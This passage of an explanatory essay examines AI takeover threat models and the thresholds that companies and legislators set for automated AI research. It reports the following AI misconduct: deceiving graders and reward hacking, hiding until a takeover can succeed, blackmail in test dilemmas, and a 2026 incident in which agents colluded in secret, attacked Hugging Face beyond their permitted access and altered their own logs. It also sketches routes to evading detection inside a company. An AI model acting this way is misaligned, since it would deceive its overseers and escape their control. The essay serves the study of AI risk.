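This answers the objection about the off switch better than the objection that AIs depend on people. Hidden servers still need power, and chips wear out. AIs that wrecked the human economy before they had robots to replace it would soon lose their own supplies. They would need either a large robot workforce or people who kept working for them, willingly or under threat. Factories take time to build, which would limit how fast AIs could act, just as it limits how fast a country can exploit a military lead. A takeover is much easier to imagine once the world has handed much of its economy and its armed forces to AI than in the first week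 after a company trains a scientist model.

### How training could produce a motive

Cotra began her argument about motive with the qualities that make Alex useful. To advance science, Alex must understand the world well enough to handle unfamiliar situations and must plan creatively towards distant goals, and Magma deliberately trains it to do both.

Alex would also understand its own position. This kind of understanding comes in degrees. A laboratory mouse may know that people control its surroundings but has no idea what an experiment is, a dog can learn that taking food is safer when nobody is watching, and a student may know which political opinions a professor likes to see in an essay. Cotra expected Alex to understand its graders better than the student understands the professor, because it would receive an enormous amount of human feedback, read about machine learning and do machine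 learning research itself.

Magma's graders would sometimes reward false answers because they believed them. Cotra imagined the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding this than by saying it. Suppose that Magma's graders misjudge two answers in every 100, and that Alex can tell which two. A model that always answers honestly gets full reward for 98 answers, while one that tells the graders whatever they believe gets it for all 100, so training favours the second model. Cotra called the second model's behaviour "playing the training game".

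Magma could hire more thoughtful graders and set traps to catch dishonesty. Alex would then score best by exploiting the graders' remaining mistakes and recognising the traps. Even if Magma eliminated every lie that raised Alex's score, honesty would score only as well as doing whatever earned the highest score.

Human graders now matter less than they did in Cotra's scenario. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that much of the progress of the past two years came from tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each task hundreds of times, and training reinforces every attempt that reaches the right answer. The program checks only the final answer, so training reinforces an attempt that cheated as much as one that did the work. Flattery doesn't work on a program as it might on a human grader, but a model can easily fool the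 program in ways its designers didn't foresee.

Cotra didn't think this would be a catastrophe while Alex remained in the laboratory, since employees and advertisers shade the truth all the time. The danger grows when Magma releases huge numbers of copies and their research advances beyond what humans can understand. She compared Magma's staff to someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. Because the staff could no longer judge individual decisions, they would reward the copies for crude signs of success, such as rising profits.

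Pleasing the graders would then no longer earn the most reward. Copies that were strong enough could seize the computers that recorded their rewards, set the numbers as high as possible and stop anyone from changing them back. They could also feed people false reports indefinitely.

Alex might care about something other than reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people want friendship, money and prestige. Training could likewise leave Alex with a mixture of aims only indirectly related to reward. Cotra thought most of these aims would be easier to pursue if people couldn't retrain or delete the copies. Alex might sincerely want to help humanity, but it would still have had to play the training game to score as well as its competitors, so people couldn't tell from its record whether it was benevolent.

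Magma might catch Alex in an early attempt to gain control and penalise it. Cotra feared that this would teach Alex to wait until it could succeed, since it would be penalised only for attempts that people discovered in time. Fixing faults makes ordinary software safer, but here each fix might make the remaining fault harder to find.

The weakest step in the argument is from misbehaviour in training to a bid for power. A model that misleads its graders might have learned thousands of separate habits, with no general aim behind them. Cotra expected it to learn a single strategy that would carry over to new situations, because Magma trains Alex to apply its skills in new situations. On her account, a takeover would be an example of training generalising well. How training generalises is therefore a central question, and researchers can study part of it in weaker models.

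### Whether science requires goals

Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett argued in 2024 that the skills that make an AI good at novel science also make misaligned goals likely, even if graders make no mistakes. Research on the scale of curing cancer runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw, so people can specify the result they want but not the steps. To succeed, a system must keep finding new ways to reach that result when old ones fail. In their view, such a system is in effect pursuing a goal, and training on its behaviour is too imprecise to ensure that the goal is the one its developers intended.

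Bengio's Scientist AI and Drexler's separate services are both ways of trying to avoid this, but companies have mostly chosen to build agents.

Gillen and Barnett's argument is stronger for persistence than for ambition. OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for days, which requires no aim beyond finding a proof. But mathematics is an unusually safe test because there is little to gain from acting outside the problem. A cancer project needs money, equipment and permission, and people who withheld them could be obstacles to an AI that persisted with the project.

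### The case for optimism

Early in 2026, some researchers thought alignment was becoming easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported in March that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

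One reason for this optimism is that language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about kindness, promises and fairness, before anyone rewards them for results. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier system, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system human values. Garriga-Alonso thought that language models now understood those values "fairly innately".

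Alex could understand its graders' values without acting on them, and it would need that understanding to deceive them. But reading might also give a model decent habits that later training preserves. Some people had made a similar argument to Cotra, that honesty is a simple strategy which training would find first and might keep even if deceit scored slightly better. She replied that this was a brittle assumption, because training would have to be powerful enough to produce a great scientist, yet miss a higher-scoring strategy in exactly the way that suited its developers.

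Optimists also expect to learn from failures. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued that safeguards can develop step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso added that new models are too expensive and improve too smoothly for one to suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Researchers can also deliberately create misaligned models, study how the misalignment arises and try to remove it.

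This is a strong answer to the fear that a single untested machine will escape on its first day. It is less effective against Cotra's story, in which the copies behave well for a long time and people give them more and more responsibility. She also pointed out that if a fault disappears after training and similar faults stop appearing, the model may have become honest or may have learned to recognise tests, so the same result can encourage both sides. Nobody can safely find out which is true by giving the model a real opportunity to take over.

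### Does good behaviour carry over?

Anthropic has tested whether alignment training works in situations unlike those used in training. Its researchers had found that models sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an AI agent discovers that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can use this to blackmail the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing such behavior in older Claude models.

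Researchers first tried the obvious method, training a model on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in its tests, in which the AI resisted temptation. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

A different kind of training matched the best direct training with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The examples showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas. The AI in the examples never had to resist a temptation of its own, yet training on them improved the model's conduct when it was tempted. In separate experiments, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the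 rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Later reinforcement learning did not undo the benefits of training on such documents.

These results suggest that alignment training can do more than teach a model to pass tests, but they also show how easily it can teach only that. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the scores but didn't reduce misconduct on the separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

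The work also complicates the hopeful account of human writing. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the old models misbehaved largely because their safety training hadn't covered agents that use tools. Where that training didn't apply, the models seemed to treat the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and fall back on the depictions of AIs in their training data, many of them probably from science fiction. The stories about admirable AIs were meant to change how the models expected an AI to behave.

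The researchers didn't claim to know how to stop cheating in tasks that reward it, which is the most important limitation for Cotra's argument. They also wrote that their audits couldn't rule out that Claude would choose to do something catastrophic in some circumstances.

Anthropic's assessment was still fairly pessimistic in December. Jack Lindsey wrote in the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, in which some methods generalised and others didn't.

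Cotra described a takeover, which would require many copies of a model to pursue an aim together and to keep pursuing it when they knew that people would object. Poor generalisation is a somewhat different danger. It suggests a model that behaves well in some situations but not others, which could cause serious accidents without planning to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents did something close to this. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

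Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer, but OpenAI had not built that check into it.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their assignment. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, one agent acknowledged this but continued because its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI about the unauthorised coordination, and none did. Among the agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to participate,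 according to its reasoning as quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the rest. Others altered parts of the records of their own actions. The alterations that investigators found were small tests meant to help fool the scorer, but people also relied on those records.

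The incident supports several steps of Cotra's argument. The agents pursued a high score instead of what OpenAI wanted, reasoned about how OpenAI would grade them, and broke rules they understood. It also supports Karnofsky's assumption that separate agents can organise themselves without anyone telling them to, though these agents all belonged to one company. It fits Gillen and Barnett's picture of a system that responds to an obstacle by looking for another route, even an unwelcome one.

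The agents also differed from Alex in large ways. They were trying to pass a test, not to rule anything. They made little effort to hide from people, and their belief in an imaginary check falls well short of the understanding Cotra expected of Alex. They never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week the investigators studied, and their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

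When many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't discover, activity on the board fell sharply. This supports the objection about the off switch, since the group depended on somebody else's computers. But people can use an off switch only if they know they need to. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' wider hacking had gone unnoticed for two months.

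The investigation was limited. OpenAI set its scope, and the investigators spent six days at the company. They studied mainly one week of activity and didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The messages survive, so the broad facts are fairly secure, but claims about the agents' motives are less certain.

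Similar behaviour has occurred outside this test. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

### From a cheating swarm to a takeover

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, in which single agents edited a test or looked up its answers. Against that baseline, she wrote, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had long argued that AI might take over, but the incident still surprised her, because before the investigation she had thought that a few agents were stealing answers.

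Cotra also described a different route from Karnofsky's hidden servers, in which a group of agents could keep itself running in secret inside the AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and recruit each new model. The company would keep supplying chips and electricity while handing over more of its work, including the development of later AI. The group might eventually control the company and, through it, systems that governments and armed forces had come to depend on. In August Cotra thought the best agents would probably be able to maintain a lasting secret presence within six months, but she did not predict a complete takeover by then.

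This route avoids much of the problem of dependence, because people would maintain the machines without knowing whom they were helping. It still requires the agents to plan over months and to hide from people, not just from a scorer. The July agents showed little sign of the patience this would take, though Cotra thought they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

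Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, drew a similar comparison in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), arguing that the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main things missing were a view of people as obstacles and the ambition to take complete control. He also said that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, which Cotra had feared in 2022.

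Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and hoped it was much lower in practice. He acknowledged that any such number is a subjective opinion, because there is no reliable model or record of similar events to calculate it from. Dalrymple's 5–8% is for extinction, a narrower outcome than a takeover, so the two estimates conflict less than they appear to. Dalrymple made his estimate in January, six months before the attack on Hugging Face.

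## Is there a line, and who has tried to draw it

People who call the scientist model a threshold may mean any of three things. A jump is a sudden rise in effects. An action line is a point on a curve, even a smooth one, at which a company or government has decided to behave differently. A speed limit is an example, since driving at 31 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 29, but police need a specific number to enforce. A point of no return is a stage after which people can't undo what has happened. It may come at the end of a slow decline without any jump, as when the last breeding pair of a species dies.

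The claim that the first country with a scientist model would gain a decisive strategic advantage depends on a point of no return. A jump would help the leader by giving rivals less time to respond, but the advantage would not be decisive if they could still catch up. Cotra's takeover scenario also depends on a point of no return, but it doesn't require a jump, because people hand over responsibility gradually and the copies of the model act only when nobody can stop them. The forecast of decades of innovation in months requires growth so fast that it would look like a jump to anyone who checked once a year.

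Safety rules only need a set point at which action is required. Smooth improvement in AI is therefore not an argument against setting one, although it makes the exact number somewhat arbitrary.

### Doubts about a sharp line

*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is the best-known case against a jump. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked at its first test and changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AGI would have no such clear first demonstration and no such immediate effect.

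They argued that AGI would be hard to recognise because every kind of definition fails. Whether a system meets a definition based on effects, such as outperforming people at most paid work, depends on the world as well as the machine, so nobody can check until people use the machine. For example, whether an AI can do a medical researcher's job depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. A definition based on humanlike understanding requires people to see inside the system. A definition based on test scores encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests.

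The scientist model works a little better as a threshold, because a company could test most of its conditions before the wider effects arrive. But it might take years to judge how well the model chooses problems.

AI's uneven abilities also make the line hard to draw. As of 2026, AI has settled famous questions in mathematics, yet OpenAI's agents often need help with tasks that would take a person less than a day. If this pattern continues, a model might become a full scientist in computer science first, in chemistry two years later and in field ecology long after that. People could reasonably pick any of those dates as the arrival of the scientist model.

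Weaker systems will also have sped up research before a scientist model arrives. Suppose ordinary AI already makes research five times as fast as it used to be, and a scientist model makes it ten times as fast. The model looks revolutionary compared with the old pace, but its arrival only doubles the pace of the month before. Something like this early speedup has already begun in AI research at Anthropic.

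The effects outside research may take much longer. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computing did, because companies have to design products, train staff and reorganise their work. They noted that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%, and that the revolution was important because this growth lasted so long.

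This argument is good for hospitals and factories but poor for an AI company, because the company is the first user of the model it develops and its researchers can start work with it the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI research would speed up without limit, but accepted that they might be wrong and that some effects might then be sudden even if wider adoption stayed slow. They wanted early warning systems for recursive self-improvement. They objected to AGI as the thing to watch for, but left room for a line based on AI research.

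They also argued that no level of ability marks a point at which people lose control, because a system's power depends not just on its ability but on what people let it do, and people can refuse. The attack on Hugging Face weakens this argument considerably. OpenAI had intended to keep its agents isolated, but the agents used their ability to get access that nobody had granted them. Better isolation might have stopped them, so people still have choices, but those choices become harder to enforce as the agents' ability grows.

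### What feedback adds

The best reason to expect something like a jump is the feedback in AI research. If the last 1% of the work can hold back everything else, as Karnofsky's critics say, automating that 1% can allow a lot of progress at once.

Toby Ord's account of an intelligence explosion, which Clark divides into phases in *Import AI 473*, suggests a period of transition more than a line. At first, people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, the time between generations of AI shrinks towards the limit set by machine speed, and the growth rate itself rises. Once that time can't shrink much further, progress becomes exponential again at the new, faster rate, and eventually it levels off. The dangerous period would be the one when the growth rate is rising, which begins before full automation.

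Even a line that is sharp in the mathematics may be undetectable in practice. In the growth model used earlier, progress accelerates if *r*, the return on research effort, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the fifth takes about 5.7 months when *r* is 1.02 and about 6.3 months when *r* is 0.98. After more than two years, an observer with ordinary data couldn't tell which side of the line the company was on.

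If *r* were far above 1, the difference would soon be obvious, but there would be less time to act on it. This is a reason to choose an action line in advance. A company with a system that can improve itself also has an extremely valuable product, so its managers have a strong incentive to decide that the system hasn't reached the line yet.

### The companies' lines

Three leading companies have published lines for AI research at which they say they will act. The current versions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest version of which took effect in July. The table gives the highest line in each.

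| Company | What crosses the line | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or automation doubles the pace of AI progress | More disclosure and security work, with a delay only in certain competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
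| Google DeepMind | AI could do the work of any of its AI research teams at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use | An internal governance body |

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's line comes closest to describing a scientist model. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, excellent research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic gave energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now it tests only for AI research.

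There are two ways to cross the line. Anthropic's models might become good enough to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or there might be "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress is at least twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much. For this to count, automation must plausibly be responsible for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to still greater acceleration.

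To show what doubling the pace would require, Anthropic gave the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the original rate (3 × 3 × 3), so software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

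METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, about twice the historical rate, falls almost exactly on this line, but METR was unsure enough that the true figure could be on either side. Cotra thought the company appeared to have crossed it already. Whether it has also depends on which past period is used as the baseline and whether the acceleration will continue, and reasonable people can disagree about both.

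Anthropic has rewritten the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that the pace of AI progress had to double, not the productivity of its researchers. In July it addressed the case in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors slow it down by as much. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI restores it to the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate. Anthropic would not count the line as crossed in this case, because the trend might continue without accelerating. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

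These changes make sense if the purpose is to detect runaway self-improvement, but they also show the weakness of a line that a company can redraw as the company gets close to it. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy set a lower line at the full automation of entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that line, but that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. The current version has no such lower line, though Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add one that is easier to measure and triggers milder precautions.

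#### Anthropic's pause commitments

The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also changed what happens when a model passes a threshold. In the May 2025 version, the company promised to deploy or keep such a model only once it had the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the recommended standards alone. It recommends that a developer at this line have a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own chief executive could steal the model or misuse it to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by itself.

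Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment in two cases. The first is when it has or will soon have a model past the line, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will match those measures before going ahead. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless rival, which is a likely situation with OpenAI and Google close behind.

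Anthropic's reason was that a careful company that stopped alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace and would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The argument is serious, but if every company makes it about the others, none of them stops. Anthropic recognised this as a collective action problem and wanted outside bodies to govern all leading developers. It also wrote that it could still pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

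Other consequences are firmer. If a risk report on a model past the line omits so much that outsiders can't judge it, at least one external reviewer must see a fuller version and publish an assessment. Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage or theft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether the company may proceed. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

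#### OpenAI

OpenAI has two lines for self-improvement. A model reaches one of them, "High", when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The research intern that the company announced in September sounds close to this. OpenAI requires only stronger security controls for a model that reaches High.

At the "Critical" line, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The early sign that a model has reached this line is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign is that a generation of improvement, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months.

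If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the 2024 pace before it could confirm from the late sign that it should have stopped. A halt that depended on this sign would start about four model generations after the acceleration began. A timely halt therefore depends mostly on the early sign, but OpenAI gave no test for it. AlphaFold was already superhuman at predicting protein structures in 2020 without being a researcher, so someone has to decide which superhuman skills count.

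People at OpenAI decide whether a model has reached the company's red line for self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Other leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks but none tested it for self-improvement. It proposes that independent bodies decide whether a model has reached the line. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though those bodies would still depend on the company for data about its own research.

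After the attack on Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether OpenAI had crossed its Critical threshold for hacking, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious kind of software flaw than the one the agents had exploited.

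OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the hacking threshold. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra that month disrupted research but did not halt it, because researchers moved much of their work to other models. Restrictions triggered by a self-improvement threshold would be even easier to get around by switching models if several of the company's models could do the research.

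#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's lower line requires that people have used a model to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model reaches the higher line if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI, at about the same cost. "Any team" presumably means every team, since a model that could replace only the easiest one would matter much less.

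The lower line calls for level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, and the higher line calls for level 4. The company set different levels because it expected stolen weights to be more useful at the higher line, where a thief with enough chips might soon reach far more powerful systems. At the lower line, it expected the acceleration to come from many models built into how Google works, so a thief would gain less from stealing one.

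The company must accept a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is low enough, before it releases a model past either line or uses it internally for something as risky as automating AI research. It can continue developing the model without one. It may also settle for weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other companies provide for similar models. Google DeepMind defended this by pointing out that strict security at one company does little good if others leave equally dangerous models unprotected.

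The company uses tests to warn it before a model gets close to a line, and it can check how fast its own research is going. For most risks, it worries that outsiders might get more out of a model than its testers did, but that is unlikely for AI research because few outsiders put more effort into it than Google does. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current version, welcomed several changes but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

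#### One company, three verdicts

A company that had used AI to double the speed of its research could be over one of these lines and far short of another. It would probably meet Anthropic's definition if the acceleration seemed likely to continue, and it might meet Google DeepMind's lower one, which gives no number. But OpenAI's late sign requires completing in four weeks a generation that took 20 in 2024, and this company would need about ten. The companies agree that automated AI research calls for special treatment but differ on how much automation counts.

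### Why the lines are about AI research

None of these lines is a test for a scientist model. A system that could do first-rate work in materials science and energy but only mediocre work in AI research would not cross any of them as the companies now apply them. Separate thresholds for biological weapons and hacking would cover some dangerous science. Anthropic has a line for AI that can replace the handful of specialists able to develop new biological weapons. But the companies have no comparable test for a model that makes ordinary physics or engineering ten times as fast.

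Anthropic said it started with AI research because current models are good at it, it is easier to test than other fields, and rapid progress there could soon produce all the other dangers. The company had earlier suggested that automated AI research might also be an early warning of automation elsewhere.

These are sensible reasons for testing AI research first, but the warning would fail if models gained abilities in a different order. A model might become excellent at chemistry thanks to cheap laboratory robots and good chemical data while limited computing power still held back AI research. Anthropic's broader definition would cover that model, but the company would have to notice it without a test.

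### Bills in Congress

The two main bills of 2026 on AI risk draw their lines elsewhere. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with about 560 billion parameters reaches that figure after 30 trillion tokens.

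Additional duties depend on a developer's revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, undergo yearly audits and report on catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also need an independent organisation to assess its safeguards continuously.

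Computing power and spending are much easier to observe than research ability, but they are only rough substitutes for it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If training became ten times as efficient, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations and avoid the rules. The leading companies would still be covered because they keep training larger models, so this loophole would mostly benefit developers a year or two behind them.

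The bill requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, so it would not settle whether AI progress has to double or quintuple to cross one. But companies would have to follow the frameworks they publish, which alone would be an important change because their current policies are largely voluntary.

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, committed certain crimes without meaningful human oversight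 or escaped control. A scientist model that stayed under its owner's control and made research ten times as fast would not meet these conditions, even if it greatly upset the balance of power.

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that under the bill, the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident would qualify even without harm. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for these risks. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

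The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, does mention automated research. PYMNTS reported that developers would have to tell the Department of Commerce about certain incidents within seven days, and that the department would have to inform Congress of the gravest threats within 48 hours. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, quotes the bill's clause on models that a company uses only internally. The clause covers a model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research.

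The word "unprompted" makes this a strange line. The clause would cover an agent that started improving AI systems on its own initiative, which is worth reporting. But a company that told its model to automate the research department might have nothing to report under it, even if the model succeeded. The bill is also at an early stage. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and a referral to the same House committee.

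A third bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit systems outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, and it would pause advanced AI development. The bill includes precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late. But useful products may also have these traits, and *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would draw the line closer to the ones the companies use.

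### A threshold for slowing down

Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed something between disclosure and a ban. They were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" development. Under Fist and colleagues' proposal, if pacing became necessary, the government would first specify how much automation of AI research was likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded this threshold would then have an incentive to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

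Under the proposal, a company that reached the threshold would change direction rather than stop. This suits the uncertainty well, because if the threshold turned out to be too low, the company would still have done useful work. Fist and colleagues were not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they proposed 23 preparatory steps that they thought worthwhile either way, such as better ways of verifying agreements and more expertise in government.

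So far the threshold is a think tank's proposal that doesn't yet specify a number, and no bill would set one. The measurements needed to choose a number may not be available when someone has to. Fist and colleagues wanted companies to publish how much of their research AI does, but they opposed a legal duty to do so and would limit mandatory disclosure to risk management. A company close to the threshold would have the strongest reason to keep its figures private.

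Clark described a separate research agenda on pacing, by a group from several universities and research organisations. Its questions include who has the authority to decide that a trigger has been met and how much error is acceptable in order to act quickly. Another is whether a developer must fix the problem that set off the trigger or may switch to another line of research. OpenAI's researchers did the latter in August when they moved from Astra to other models.

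### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also enforce a line against one another without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate.

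The trigger for nuclear retaliation is hard to miss, but sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, so a state must judge what the rival's AI is about to become. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, objected that this kind of deterrence is stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects and can disrupt them. They thought both conditions probably held in 2025, because leading models needed many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

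Anthropic's difficulty with its own line strengthens their objection. The company has complete access to its models, staff and records and still finds "dramatic acceleration" hard to define. A foreign intelligence service would have to recognise it from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and perhaps a few informants.

Governments would often misjudge AI projects even if their spies were good. Suppose that 5 in every 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 90% of those bids but also wrongly flag 10% of the other projects. They would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 other projects on average, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack projects that weren't bids for dominance, but if it waited for certainty, it might be too late to stop a real one.

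Security creates a further problem. Barnett and Scher pointed out that projects would need enough protection to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but not so much that rival states couldn't look inside and interfere. The fourth security level, which Google DeepMind recommends for automated AI research, would make theft harder, and probably spying by rival states too.

Clark described a RAND paper that listed seven possible strategies and recommended keeping many options open. In one of them, the United States would stop its own development above set thresholds while preventing, or if necessary destroying, foreign programmes that went further. A state that kept to a threshold itself would have a better claim to enforce it on others. It would still need a threshold that outsiders can check, and the easiest thing to check is the size of a data centre. A threshold based on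 size would cover a company serving a billion chatbot users but not a smaller company whose model had just learned to do its researchers' jobs.
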